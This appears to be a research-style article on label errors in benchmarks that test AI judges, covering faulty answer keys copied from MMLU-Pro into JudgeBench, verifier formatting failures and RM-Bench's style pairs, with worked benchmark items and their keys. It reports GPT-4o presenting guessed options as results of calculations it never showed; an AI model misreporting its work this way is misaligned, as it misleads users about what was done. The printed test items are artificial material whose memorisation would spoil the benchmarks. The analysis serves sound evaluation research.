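# Label errors and flawed reasoning behind correct answers in benchmarks that test AI judges by verified correctness

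## How judge benchmarks take their labels from checked answers

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the responses of other models. It usually receives a question and two responses and picks the better response. A reward model, which gives a single response a numerical score, can also serve as a judge if someone compares its scores for the two responses. Judges took over much of this work from human raters, who are slow and expensive. Developers use judges to rank models, to supply the signal that trains a model, and to select one answer from many samples.

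All of this depends on the judge being right, and judges make mistakes. Many favour the response they see first, or text they wrote themselves. They also make more mistakes on hard material. *AgentJudgeBench* is a set of 3,808 tasks in which a model has to call outside tools in the right order. On the hard tasks, every judge tested was between 77% and 82% accurate without a reference answer, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

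Researchers test judges with benchmarks, as they do other models. A judge benchmark is a collection of response pairs, each consisting of one question and two responses. The builders mark one response in each pair as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). The judge does not see these marks, and its measured accuracy is the share of pairs on which it agrees with them. Its true accuracy is the share on which it would agree with error-free marks. Nobody can observe true accuracy directly, and measured accuracy can differ from it when some of the marks are wrong.

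### From human preference to verified correctness

Well-known early benchmarks for judges, such as MT-Bench, scored a judge by how often it agreed with human annotators' preferences between two responses. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) objected in *JudgeBench* that this works only if annotators can tell which response is right. A crowd worker with a few minutes can say which of two emails sounds friendlier, but will struggle to find the faulty line in a proof or a bug in forty lines of code. The worker may then choose the longer or more plausible-sounding response. This objection is more a premise of the benchmark's design than a finding, since the paper's experiments test models and not annotators.

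Tan and colleagues rank three criteria for comparing responses. A response must first follow the instruction. Between two responses that do, the factually and logically correct one should win, and style should count only when both are correct. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't try to answer the question. Human raters judge instruction following and style well enough, but as questions get harder they become unable to judge correctness, which is the criterion JudgeBench isolates.

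Correctness can also be checked automatically. Exams, logic puzzles and programming contests come with an answer key (a reference answer to each question) or with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A verifier, the program or model that decides whether a response matches the key or passes the tests, can then mark thousands of responses without relying on anyone's opinion.

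### How JudgeBench turns exam questions into pairs

JudgeBench appeared in October 2024, and Tan and colleagues published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Its pipeline works in principle on any dataset that has an answer key and a verifier.

1. Take questions from an existing hard dataset.
2. Have one strong model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answer each question several times.
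3. Run the verifier on every response.
4. Throw out each question on which all the responses were correct or all were incorrect.
5. From each remaining question, form a pair out of one correct and one incorrect response. The correct one becomes the chosen response.

The questions come from three datasets. MMLU-Pro holds 12,032 college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines, and each question has up to ten options. LiveBench adds new questions every month, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Its reasoning and mathematics sections draw on sources such as logic-grid puzzles and the American AMC12 and USAMO competitions. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest sites.

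The filter removed about three quarters of the sampled MMLU-Pro questions. Tan and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of 14 disciplines, and GPT-4o produced both a correct and an incorrect response to only 347 of the 1,400. From these they took 11 pairs per discipline. The finished benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 in general knowledge (the MMLU-Pro questions), 98 in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding. For the MMLU-Pro and LiveBench questions, they also used a second language model to check the answers and dropped responses where its verdict differed from the program's.

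JudgeBench is small, so Tan and colleagues tested whether it was too small by enlarging the knowledge part fivefold, to 770 pairs, and running six judges on both versions. The ranking stayed the same, though individual scores moved by up to about four points. JudgeBench is therefore more reliable for ranking judges than for measuring exactly how good each one is.

Tan and colleagues give several reasons for taking both responses in JudgeBench from a single model. If the responses came from different models, the wrong one would often come from the weaker model and be easy to spot. Models also differ in style, so a judge could learn to pick the stronger model's style without checking the answers. And since judges tend to favour their own writing, using several models would add a bias that is hard to measure or remove. Using one model mostly removes these cues. The correct responses in JudgeBench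 average 562 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) and the incorrect ones 561, so a judge that always picks the longer response gains nothing.

Another reason for the choice is that a model that answers a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next presumably can't reliably identify which answer is right, so the pair should be hard for it to judge. The results support this fairly well, since judging the pairs was about as hard as solving the questions. When Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on both tasks, it solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%.

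A model is at a disadvantage when it judges responses it wrote. Tan and colleagues measured this by building a second set of 270 pairs from responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, slightly below its 56.6% on its own, even though it was no longer judging its own work. Tan and colleagues conclude that the stronger model's mistakes are harder for every judge to catch. A JudgeBench score therefore depends partly on the errors GPT-4o made in 2024, since those are the ones every later judge has to find.

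### The scoring rule and the scores

The order of the responses affects judges' verdicts, so each judge evaluates every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. It gets the point if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. The pair counts as wrong if the judge picks a different response each time or declares two ties.

The rule is stricter than Tan and colleagues' random baseline of 50% suggests. That baseline fits a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps that guess when the order is swapped. A judge that tossed a coin in each trial would be right both times on only a quarter of the pairs, and one that always picked the first response would score zero. This helps to explain some odd results at release. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained to judge, scored 25.1% and gave inconsistent verdicts on 59.7% of the pairs, not far from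 the 25% and 50% that coin tosses would produce. A score below 50% on JudgeBench therefore need not mean that a judge systematically prefers wrong answers. Reward models score each response separately, so the order cannot affect them, which may account for some of the lead that Tan and colleagues report for them over prompted judges.

In the release scores, which are now dated, GPT-4o reached 50.9% when asked only for its preference and 56.6% with a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer before comparing. The best score in the first version of the paper was 75.4%, from o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. A revised version added o3-mini, a later model of the same type, which reached 80.9% at its high reasoning setting. The reasoning part of RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, had little room left for improvement by then, with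 the strongest model scoring up to 97%.

JudgeBench has since gone the same way. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, ran seventeen judges on all 350 pairs and recorded how often each was right when it saw a pair in one order only, and how often it was right in both. Their judges had no tie option, so being right in both orders amounts to the original rule. Some of their results:

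| Judge | Correct in one order (%) | Correct in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1 | 92.9 |

The gap between the columns comes from the scoring rule, which lowers GPT-4.1's score by more than 13 points but barely changes GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-4.1 mini picked the first response in both orders on 83 of the 350 pairs. Comparing a 2026 score with one from 2024 requires knowing which rule produced each.

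Even under the same rule, the results are only loosely comparable. Li and colleagues asked for a verdict with probabilities and no written explanation, and ran most of the reasoning models at low effort, whereas Tan and colleagues had the judge write out an answer and an analysis. Still, a rise from 57% to 93% is too large to result from the prompt. The rise also doesn't depend on GPT-4o's mistakes having become easy to recognise, since GPT-6 Astra was right 94.7% of the time on 170 of the pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with each pair shown in a single order.

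Label errors matter more when a judge makes few mistakes. GPT-4o missed 152 of the 350 pairs, so ten wrong labels among them would have made little difference to how it was viewed. GPT-6 Astra missed 25, so if ten of those labels were wrong, two fifths of its apparent mistakes would be errors in the benchmark.

### Outcome labels and process labels

To see what can go wrong with a label, it helps to look at what the verifier actually examines. Take a simple question. Mia buys 2 notebooks at £2 each and a pen for £3; how much does she pay? The answer key holds £7. One response runs:

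- Step 1: There are 2 notebooks and the price is £2, so the notebooks cost 2 + 2 = £4.
- Step 2: With the pen, that makes 4 + 3 = £7.

The final answer is correct, but step 1 is not valid. It adds the number of notebooks to the price instead of multiplying them, which gives the right result only because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are equal. With three notebooks, the same method would give £5 instead of the correct £6.

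An outcome label depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so this response is labeled "correct". A process label records whether each step is valid or, in a common shorter form, only the position of the first invalid step, which here is step 1. A solution like this, with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step, is a false positive.

Suppose another response multiplies correctly in step 1 to get £4, but then writes 4 + 3 = £8 in step 2. Its outcome label is "incorrect", and its process label points to step 2. If a benchmark paired these two responses, the one with the wrong method would be the chosen response, and a judge that preferred the sound method with the careless sum would be marked wrong. Reasonable people could disagree about which response is better, but the outcome labels depend only on the final answer.

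JudgeBench bases all its labels on outcomes. For the exam questions and puzzles, the verifier checks only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. For the programming problems, it runs the finished program and ignores the explanation around it. Tan and colleagues describe their target as "factual and logical correctness", but these checks provide only indirect evidence of logical correctness.

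### Where a label can fail

JudgeBench is one of several benchmarks that take labels from checked answers. RM-Bench uses answer matching and unit tests for its mathematics and coding questions, then presents each correct and incorrect response in three writing styles to test whether more elaborate writing misleads a judge. RewardBench 2 sets one preferred response against three rejected ones and takes some of its labels from automatic checks. The correctness part of PPE, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, pairs correct with incorrect responses to questions whose answers a program can check. All of these benchmarks can have the same faults, which may come from the answer key, the verifier, or the reasoning behind a correct answer.

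Suppose the answer key for a ten-option question lists C, but the true answer is F. Every response that ends in C then counts as correct. If such a response is paired with one that ends in F, the pair gets a flipped label, which marks the worse response as better, and a judge that knows the subject and picks F is marked wrong. If it is paired with one that ends in A, both responses are wrong. The pair is then ill-posed because neither response is better by the benchmark's own standard, and a judge can only guess which wrong answer matches the key.

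JudgeBench takes its answer keys from its source datasets, which is common practice. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that builders fix their labels at release and rarely look at them again, while others copy those labels into new benchmarks, errors included. They list these inherited mistakes among the causes of wrong labels, along with questions too ambiguous to have a single defensible answer.

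JudgeBench's filter may raise the share of bad keys. The pipeline keeps questions on which a model gets mixed results, and a model that usually answers F and occasionally C will get mixed results on the question above. The filter also discards all the questions with sound keys that GPT-4o got right on every attempt. It removes some bad keys too, since a model that never answers C leaves no "correct" response to build a pair from. Only inspecting the pairs can show which effect is larger.

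The verifier, which checks responses automatically, can produce a wrong label even when the answer key is correct. Before it can compare a response with the key, it has to find the answer in the text, a step known as answer extraction. If a response reaches the right option but writes it in a form the verifier does not recognise, the verifier labels it incorrect, and the pair built from it may contain two correct responses. Unit tests can also make the opposite error, passing a faulty program because none of the test inputs triggers the fault.

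Any verifier would pass the response about the notebooks, and would be right to do so. Such responses can arise in JudgeBench because its prompt for multiple-choice questions told GPT-4o to make its best guess if it could not determine the answer, and a blind guess among ten options matches the key one time in ten. The filter also favours questions on which the model was unsure. When a lucky guess is labelled the better response, the label is accurate if it means only that the final answer matches the key. But Tan and colleagues intend it to mean that the response is logically correct, which nobody checked.

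## A wrong answer key copied from MMLU-Pro into JudgeBench

In JudgeBench item knowledge.104, a hawk flying at 15 m/s at a height of 180 m drops its prey. The prey falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45, where y is its height above the ground and x is the horizontal distance, both in metres. The task is to find how far the prey travels before it hits the ground, to the nearest tenth of a metre, and choose from ten options between 180.0 m and 245.6 m. The answer key lists B, 198.7 m, but the correct answer is F, 209.1 m.

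The distance is the length of the curve, which takes a few lines of calculus to find:

1. The prey lands where y = 0. There x² = 180 × 45 = 8,100, so x = 90.
2. The slope of the curve at x is −2x/45. While the prey moves a tiny distance dx sideways it falls by (2x/45) dx, so by Pythagoras it travels √(1 + (2x/45)²) dx.
3. Adding up these pieces gives L = ∫ √(1 + (2x/45)²) dx, from x = 0 to x = 90.
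4. Substituting u = 2x/45, so that dx = 22.5 du, turns this into L = 22.5 ∫ √(1 + u²) du, from u = 0 to u = 4.
5. The integral of √(1 + u²) is (u√(1 + u²) + arsinh u)/2, where arsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine. So L = 22.5 × (4√17 + arsinh 4)/2 ≈ 22.5 × (16.492 + 2.095)/2 ≈ 209.1 m.

Geometry also shows, without calculus, that the key's answer of 198.7 m is too short. The straight line from the point of release to the point of landing is √(180² + 90²) ≈ 201.2 m long, and no path between the two points can be shorter.

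### Two wrong responses

The chosen response ends in B, 198.7 m, and the rejected one in E, 202.7 m, so both are wrong. GPT-4o set up the correct integral both times but failed to evaluate it. It attributed 198.7 to "a common numerical integration technique" and 202.7 to numerical methods or "pre-calculated integral values", but neither response contains the calculation. Each value exactly matches one of the ten options, so GPT-4o probably picked an option and presented it as a result. The prompt's instruction to make a best guess more or less encourages this.

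The pair is ill-posed because JudgeBench's standard is correctness and neither response is correct. If anything, the rejected response is better. It misses the true length of 209.1 m by 6.4 m, compared with 10.4 m for the chosen one, and its answer is at least longer than the straight line. A judge that calculates the true length and prefers the nearer answer gets no point. Neither does a judge that declares a tie in both orders, although a tie is the most accurate verdict available. Land and Bikel found the item with a statistical method that flags labels that stronger models reject more often than weaker models do.

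### From SciBench to JudgeBench

Land and Bikel traced the question back through two earlier datasets. It began as a calculus exercise in SciBench, a collection of university-level science problems, which gives the correct answer, 209.1 m. MMLU-Pro made it multiple-choice, with wrong options written by a language model. The correct value is option F, but the MMLU-Pro key lists B. It is unclear how that happened. JudgeBench then copied both the question and the wrong key.

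JudgeBench's checks were unlikely to catch this error. The program that marks MMLU-Pro responses compares the letter given in the response with the letter stored in the answer key. Tan and colleagues added a second check by a language model because the program sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Both hawk responses used the requested format, a letter repeated five times.

Other benchmarks also contain copied errors. One problem in GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, asks how many apples Marin and his neighbour Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The answer is 240, but GSM8K's key lists 150, which would be right if Nancy ate only one apple a day. When other researchers built a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, they kept 150 as the correct option. Land and Bikel note that 240 is not among the options, so a model that solves the problem cannot select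 its answer.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

A key can also be subjective rather than wrong. Item knowledge.42 in JudgeBench asks for the most common way in which a virus kills a cell. The key is I, "Induces apoptosis via caspases". Apoptosis is a cell's programmed self-destruction, and caspases are the enzymes that carry it out. The rejected response gave H, "Causes the cell to explode through rapid replication", which loosely describes lysis, the bursting of an infected cell. According to Land and Bikel, lysis is cited in the literature as the most common mechanism just as often as apoptosis, so they count the label as subjective.

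This question comes from MMLU, an older set of exam questions in 57 subjects that supplied much of the material for MMLU-Pro. The MMLU version had four options, and lysis was not one of them, so apoptosis was a reasonable key. MMLU-Pro's builders then had GPT-4 Turbo write additional options to bring the total to ten. More wrong options make a question harder to guess, but lysis, one of the options added here, was not wrong. If, hypothetically, one generated option in a hundred were defensible, about 6% of the questions that gained six options would have a second good answer. Land and Bikel trace most of the errors they examined in JudgeBench's knowledge questions to this expansion.

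Another ambiguous JudgeBench item dates back to MMLU. It asks which of four qualities, such as reputation, is missing from a list of criteria for picking an opinion leader to support a publicity campaign. The list presumably comes from a textbook that the question neither quotes nor names. MMLU-Pro kept the item with its original four options, and JudgeBench took it from there. In both of its responses, GPT-4o described all four qualities as important and then guessed. One guess matched the key and became the chosen response, but a judge without access to the list can only guess which response is correct.

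A similar case comes from LiveBench, the source of JudgeBench's reasoning and mathematics questions. The question is about the geometric mean of 8 and −10, which is the square root of their product, −80. The answer key gives the complex number 4i√5. The rejected response is that the mean is undefined, which is the usual convention for real numbers, and the question does not specify whether complex numbers are allowed.

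### How common are faulty keys in the source datasets?

The most thorough evidence concerns MMLU. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 drawn at random from each of the 57 subjects. The experts checked first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the answer key. They consulted the original source of a question when they could find it. The re-annotated dataset is called MMLU-Redux.

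More than 9% of the sampled questions had some fault. Since the subjects differ in size, Gema and colleagues reweighted the sample and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. That figure includes unclear questions as well as wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys is lower.

The errors are also spread unevenly across subjects. In virology, where the virus question comes from, 57% of the sampled questions had a fault, and about three in ten had a wrong key. The fault rate was above 20% in both logical fallacies and college chemistry. Many of the faults look mechanical. In college chemistry, for example, a question that ran over several lines in the source could lose its last option because the software that read the source mistook part of the question for option A. In formal logic, one key lists (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two mean the same thing.

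The experts' judgements seem fairly reliable, though less so in virology, the most faulty subject. Three annotators independently labelled five of the most faulty subjects. Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question had a fault was 1.0 in formal logic, 0.95 in college chemistry and 0.67 in virology.

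Faults on this scale can change which model looks best. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the questions, with 57%, but first on the sound ones, with 93%. But in professional law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the questions in training and memorised the keys. If so, the same could happen with judges, and one that had memorised the hawk question's key would score higher on that question than one that did the calculation.

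The 6.49% figure does not directly apply to MMLU-Pro. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) notes that MMLU-Pro's builders had experts and annotators review the questions in several rounds, and used language models to help look for errors. This review should have removed some of MMLU's faults, but the expansion to ten options added new ones.

Even for MMLU, the error rate depends on which questions are checked. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 1,000 MMLU questions against MMLU-Redux and found 373 in both. The experts had marked only nine of these (2.4%) as flawed. The paper used these nine to test whether the probabilities that models assign to the options can reveal faulty questions. Its signals worked much better than random inspection but found only two to four of the nine. Such automatic screening helps a human reviewer decide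 where to start, but it would miss most of the errors.

### Why filtering can concentrate wrong keys

JudgeBench's filter keeps only questions where at least one of GPT-4o's responses matched the answer key and at least one did not. A short formula can be used to work out when the filter raises or lowers the share of wrong keys.

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key before filtering. Let m_w be the chance that a question with a wrong key yields mixed results, and m_r the same chance for a question with a right key. Out of all the questions, the filter keeps a share e·m_w that have wrong keys and a share (1 − e)·m_r that have right ones. So the share of wrong keys among the questions it keeps is

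P(wrong key | kept) = e·m_w / (e·m_w + (1 − e)·m_r)

The denominator is the share of all questions that survive the filter. For MMLU-Pro, the filter kept 347 of 1,400 sampled questions, or about 25%. The values of e and m_w are not known, but suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the keys were wrong and that 60% of those questions gave mixed results. Then 70 of the 1,400 questions would have wrong keys, and 42 of them would survive. Wrong keys would make up about 12% of the 347 remaining questions, more than double their share before filtering.

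The effect reverses when questions with wrong keys are less likely to give mixed results than questions with right keys (m_w < m_r). If only 10% of the wrong-key questions passed the filter, they would make up 7 of the 347, or 2%, and the filter would have lowered the share of wrong keys.

Which of these happens depends on the probability p that a single response matches the key. If GPT-4o gives k independent answers, they all match with probability p^k, all miss with probability (1 − p)^k, and are mixed with probability 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k. Mixed results are most likely when p is one half. The table gives these probabilities for five responses per question, with values of p chosen to represent typical situations.

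| Situation | Chance that one response matches the key | Chance that the question survives |
|---|---|---|
| Right key, easy question | 99% | 5% |
| Right key, hard question | 80% | 67% |
| Wrong key, model knows the true answer | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong key, model guesses among ten options | 10% | 41% |
| Two defensible options, model torn between them | 50% | 94% |

A question with a wrong key rarely passes the filter if the model knows the subject, and is most likely to pass when the model is unsure. The hawk question looks like the fourth row of the table and the virus question like the last one. Ambiguous questions are the most likely to pass, because a model that alternates between two good answers produces the disagreement that the filter selects for. Hard questions with sound keys also pass often, and they are what the filter is meant to find. Whether wrong keys end up over-represented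 therefore depends on what share of the sound questions are hard for the model.

Using a stronger model to write the responses does not settle whether wrong keys become concentrated. Such a model would rarely match a wrong key, but it would also rarely miss a right one. When both chances are small, wrong keys become concentrated if the model picks the wrongly keyed option more often than it gets a correctly keyed question wrong.

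### Evidence from questions that every model misses

An audit of medical exam questions gives some idea of how many bad keys a filter like JudgeBench's might remove. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve language models and then had Claude Opus 5.5 check the keys of 612 questions. The four leading models had disagreed on 445 of these, all twelve models had missed 107, and the other 60 were a random sample of those that all twelve had answered correctly. Claude did not see the models' answers or which group a question came from, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined each key that Claude flagged, and the flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

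In the end, 125 flags remained. They cover keys that were wrong or outdated, and questions that were ambiguous or had an equally defensible alternative. At least eight models gave the same answer on 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, and 59 of those 94 had a flagged key. Of the other 518 questions in the audit, 66 had one, or about 13%. So nearly half of the flagged keys were on questions that every model missed, and a filter that requires mixed results would have removed those questions.

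This is only a rough guide to JudgeBench. Answers from twelve models differ for more reasons than repeated answers from one model do, so a question that gives mixed results across models may not do so across repeated answers from GPT-4o. In addition, language models carried out the audit, and they may make the same errors as the models they were checking. Still, the remaining 66 flags suggest that a good number of wrong answer keys would pass such a filter.

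People repairing a benchmark can use the same pattern. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised set of questions about long documents, takes its corrections from questions that one system answered confidently but got no credit for, because annotation errors concentrate there. Such a search doesn't show how common errors are in the whole dataset. In about 95 entries, a capable system disagreed with the key, but the reviewers left the key unchanged because they could not prove it wrong.

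### The same problem in image recognition

The clearest measurements of how filtering affects labels come from image recognition, where researchers have long built hard test sets from pictures that existing models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images from scratch, so researchers can filter them and count how many of the remaining labels are wrong.

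In the full set, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one common classifier got wrong, about a quarter of the set, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Guo describes the effect with the formula above, in different notation.

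JudgeBench's filter, by contrast, discards the questions on which every response fails. In ImageNet, wrong labels are most common among the images that every classifier gets wrong, but discarding those images would still leave many wrong labels. If the single classifier belongs to the group of 66, Guo's figures imply that roughly 22% of the images that it got wrong and at least one other classifier got right were mislabelled, which is twice the rate in the full set. The comparison is loose, since these are different classifiers labelling photographs and not one language model answering exam questions several times, but it suggests that mixed results don't guarantee a correct label.

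Guo also audited ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark whose builders kept images that the model CLIP could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet. The relabelling was clear enough to judge 5,464 of these, and 32% of those had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. The builders knew that their filter might collect bad labels. They had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

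These errors both lowered and raised scores, and the effects partly cancelled out. About half of the best model's mistakes on the ImageNet images were on pictures that had no correct accepted label. But when Guo rescored the model and accepted only objects that are really in the picture, its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it also lost credit for answers that had matched wrong labels.

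ImageNet-A, another set built from classifiers' failures, had much more accurate labels. One annotator labelled 200 of its images without seeing any model's answer and could decide on 140. Of those, 10% had a wrong label, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself. Two features of its construction may explain this. The classifiers could choose among only 200 classes instead of 1,000, which in Guo's simulation of the filter led to far fewer wrong labels than the filter's strictness would suggest. People also went through the images that passed the filter and selected clear pictures of a single object. The manual inspection that Tan and colleagues describe for JudgeBench was narrower, since it covered responses on which the program and the second language model disagreed. Such an inspection can find badly formatted answers, but it would normally miss a question like the hawk's, where the format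 is fine and the key is wrong.

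## Answer matching and unit tests in JudgeBench and RM-Bench

A verifier can misgrade a response even when the answer key is right. Which errors it makes depends on how it extracts the answer from the text and compares it with the key or, for code, on how it runs the tests.

### How a verifier reads a response

For a question with a written answer, a rule-based verifier usually works in three stages:

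1. Answer extraction: it searches the text for a pattern that should hold the final answer, such as a boxed formula, a number in bold or a repeated letter.
2. Normalisation: it removes differences that don't matter, such as spaces, currency signs and commas in large numbers.
3. Comparison: it checks whether the result equals the key. It may do this character by character, as numbers within a small tolerance, or with algebra software that recognises 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2 as the same expression.

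Extraction fails when a response puts its answer somewhere unexpected and the program finds nothing or picks up another number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, mostly in verifiers that reward a model during training. One of these studies reports that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

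Normalisation can miss a case and leave "1/2" and "0.5" looking different. Xin (2026), whose audit Gupta and Joshi cite, rewrote reference answers into mathematically identical forms and ran four configurations of common mathematics verifiers on them. The most tolerant configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest accepted 53.8%. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of the rewrites. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle.

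Comparison can also be too loose. Xin found a verifier that accepts answers off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. Such a tolerance is harmless when the question asks for a measured distance, but not when it asks for an exact count, such as the number of ways to seat some guests.

To check code, the verifier extracts the program from the response, joins it to the unit tests and runs the result. This can go wrong if it extracts too much or too little, if the test machine lacks a library the program needs, or if the tests are too few or too strict.

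### JudgeBench's second check

JudgeBench prompted GPT-4o to answer multiple-choice questions by writing its chosen letter five times in a row, presumably because single capital letters are common in ordinary text. For the MMLU-Pro questions, the program took the last letter from A to J that appeared five times in a row as the answer. Tan and colleagues found that the program rejected some correct responses. In their example, GPT-4o was asked which muscle is most active when the lower jaw moves to the right. It worked out that the answer is the left lateral pterygoid, option I, but ended its response with "IIIIi". Because the last letter was lowercase, the program found no answer and marked the response incorrect.

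If that response had gone into a pair, both responses would have been right, and a judge could have earned the point by spotting the typing error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the question, the correct option and each response, and asked whether the response selected that option. GPT-4o-mini accepted "IIIIi". Tan and colleagues dropped any response for which the model's verdict differed from the program's, without trying to decide which was right.

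The two checks disagreed on about 160 of GPT-4o's 7,000 responses to the MMLU-Pro questions, or 2.3%, but JudgeBench's filter would have magnified this small disagreement. The total works out at five responses for each of the 1,400 questions. If 2.3% of correct responses failed the pattern search, each independently of the others, a question that GPT-4o got right all five times would have a 1 − 0.977⁵, or about 11%, chance of at least one failure. The filter should discard such a question, but a failure would make the results look mixed, and the filter would build a pair from two correct responses.

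The true figure would probably be lower, because verifier failures tend to cluster on the same questions and so affect fewer of them. In another study by Xin (2026), failures on eight responses to the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, which means that roughly half of the variation in whether the verifier failed came from the question. Gupta and Joshi caution that shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation.

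The second check fixes formatting errors but not wrong answer keys, such as the one for the hawk question, because GPT-4o-mini received the same key as the program. GPT-4o-mini was also not instructed to check whether the reasoning was valid. Having the key makes this task far easier than judging. GPT-4o-mini scored only 50.0% as a judge on JudgeBench, where it had no key.

### Correct responses that JudgeBench still marks as incorrect

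A few formatting problems got past both checks. In item math.53, the points P(d, −d) and Q(12 − d, 2d − 6) lie on a circle centred on the origin, and the task is to add up the two possible values of d. Both points are the same distance from the origin, so

d² + d² = (12 − d)² + (2d − 6)².

This simplifies to d² − 16d + 60 = 0, so d is 6 or 10. The two values sum to 16, which is option E. Land and Bikel found that both responses solve this equation and reach the right letter, but ignore the instruction to write it exactly five times.

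JudgeBench still marks one response as correct and the other as incorrect. Both break the same instruction and give the same correct answer, so neither should win under Tan and colleagues' ranking of criteria, and the pair is ill-posed. If the pipeline ran as described, GPT-4o-mini must also have rejected the second response, perhaps because it treated the format as part of the task.

In item math.7, which is similar, the task is to sum all the integer values that (7n + 12)/(2n + 3) takes for integer n. The values are 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the answer is 14, again option E. The chosen response ends with 14 in a box and never gives a letter. The rejected one gives the right letter but writes it eight times. A search for any five Es in a row would have accepted it.

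In item reasoning.17, two triangles lie side by side, and one straight cut divides each into two. Both responses correctly answer that there are four pieces. The rejected response explains this clearly, while the chosen one contradicts itself about whether the cut divides the triangles. The chosen response's last line puts "bold 4" in bold type. Land and Bikel think the labels arose because GPT-4o-mini took the word "bold" as the answer and marked that response incorrect. But that should have made it the rejected response, so their explanation can't be complete.

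The labels on coding questions can depend on what was installed on the test machine. Item coding.20 asks for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that are at least x places apart. The rejected program uses an efficient sorted list from an outside library, which the test machine did not have, so it crashed on import. The chosen program uses only standard tools and passed, though Land and Bikel expect it to be too slow for the longest lists the problem allows. The label records which program would run on that machine, and a judge that sees only the two programs can't know what was installed there.

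### How RM-Bench spreads one label over nine pairs

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and whether writing style affects their judgment of the content. The mathematics and coding parts start much as JudgeBench does. For mathematics, GPT-4o answers problems from MATH, and each pair has one response that matches the answer key and one that doesn't. For code, the problems come from HumanEvalPack, which covers several programming languages, and each pair has one program that passes the unit tests and one that fails them.

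RM-Bench then presents each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine pairs. A pair is easy if the chosen response has the more elaborate style, normal if both have the same style, and hard if the rejected response has the more elaborate style. A judge that does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones is probably influenced too much by style.

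All nine pairs inherit the original pair's label, so if that label is flipped, a judge that is right about the content loses nine points instead of one.

The damage is less obvious when both responses are equally good. A judge that finds no difference in content may pick the more elaborate response. It then gets the three easy pairs right and the three hard pairs wrong, and has to guess on the three normal ones. Such pairs exaggerate the bias towards style that RM-Bench was built to measure, because style was the only thing left to judge by.

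In three of RM-Bench's hard mathematics pairs, Land and Bikel found that both responses reach the correct answer and that the rejected one is better typeset. In one pair, the problem is to find where the line perpendicular to the curve y = x² at (1, 1) meets the curve again, and both responses get (−3/2, 9/4) by the same algebra. All 108 generative models in the audit disagreed with the label on all three pairs.

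The rewriting could also cause label errors, because GPT-4o might introduce a mistake into a correct solution, or fix one in an incorrect solution, after the verifier had assigned the label.

### Two faulty mathematics items

In item math/2807, the model has to decide whether f(x) = 3^(x² − 3) − |x| is even, odd or neither, and enter one of those three words. A function is even if replacing x with −x leaves it unchanged. Here (−x)² = x² and |−x| = |x|, so f(−x) = f(x) and the function is even. Both responses give this argument and conclusion, so neither is wrong. When Land and Bikel showed the pair to the 108 generative models, 100 declared a tie.

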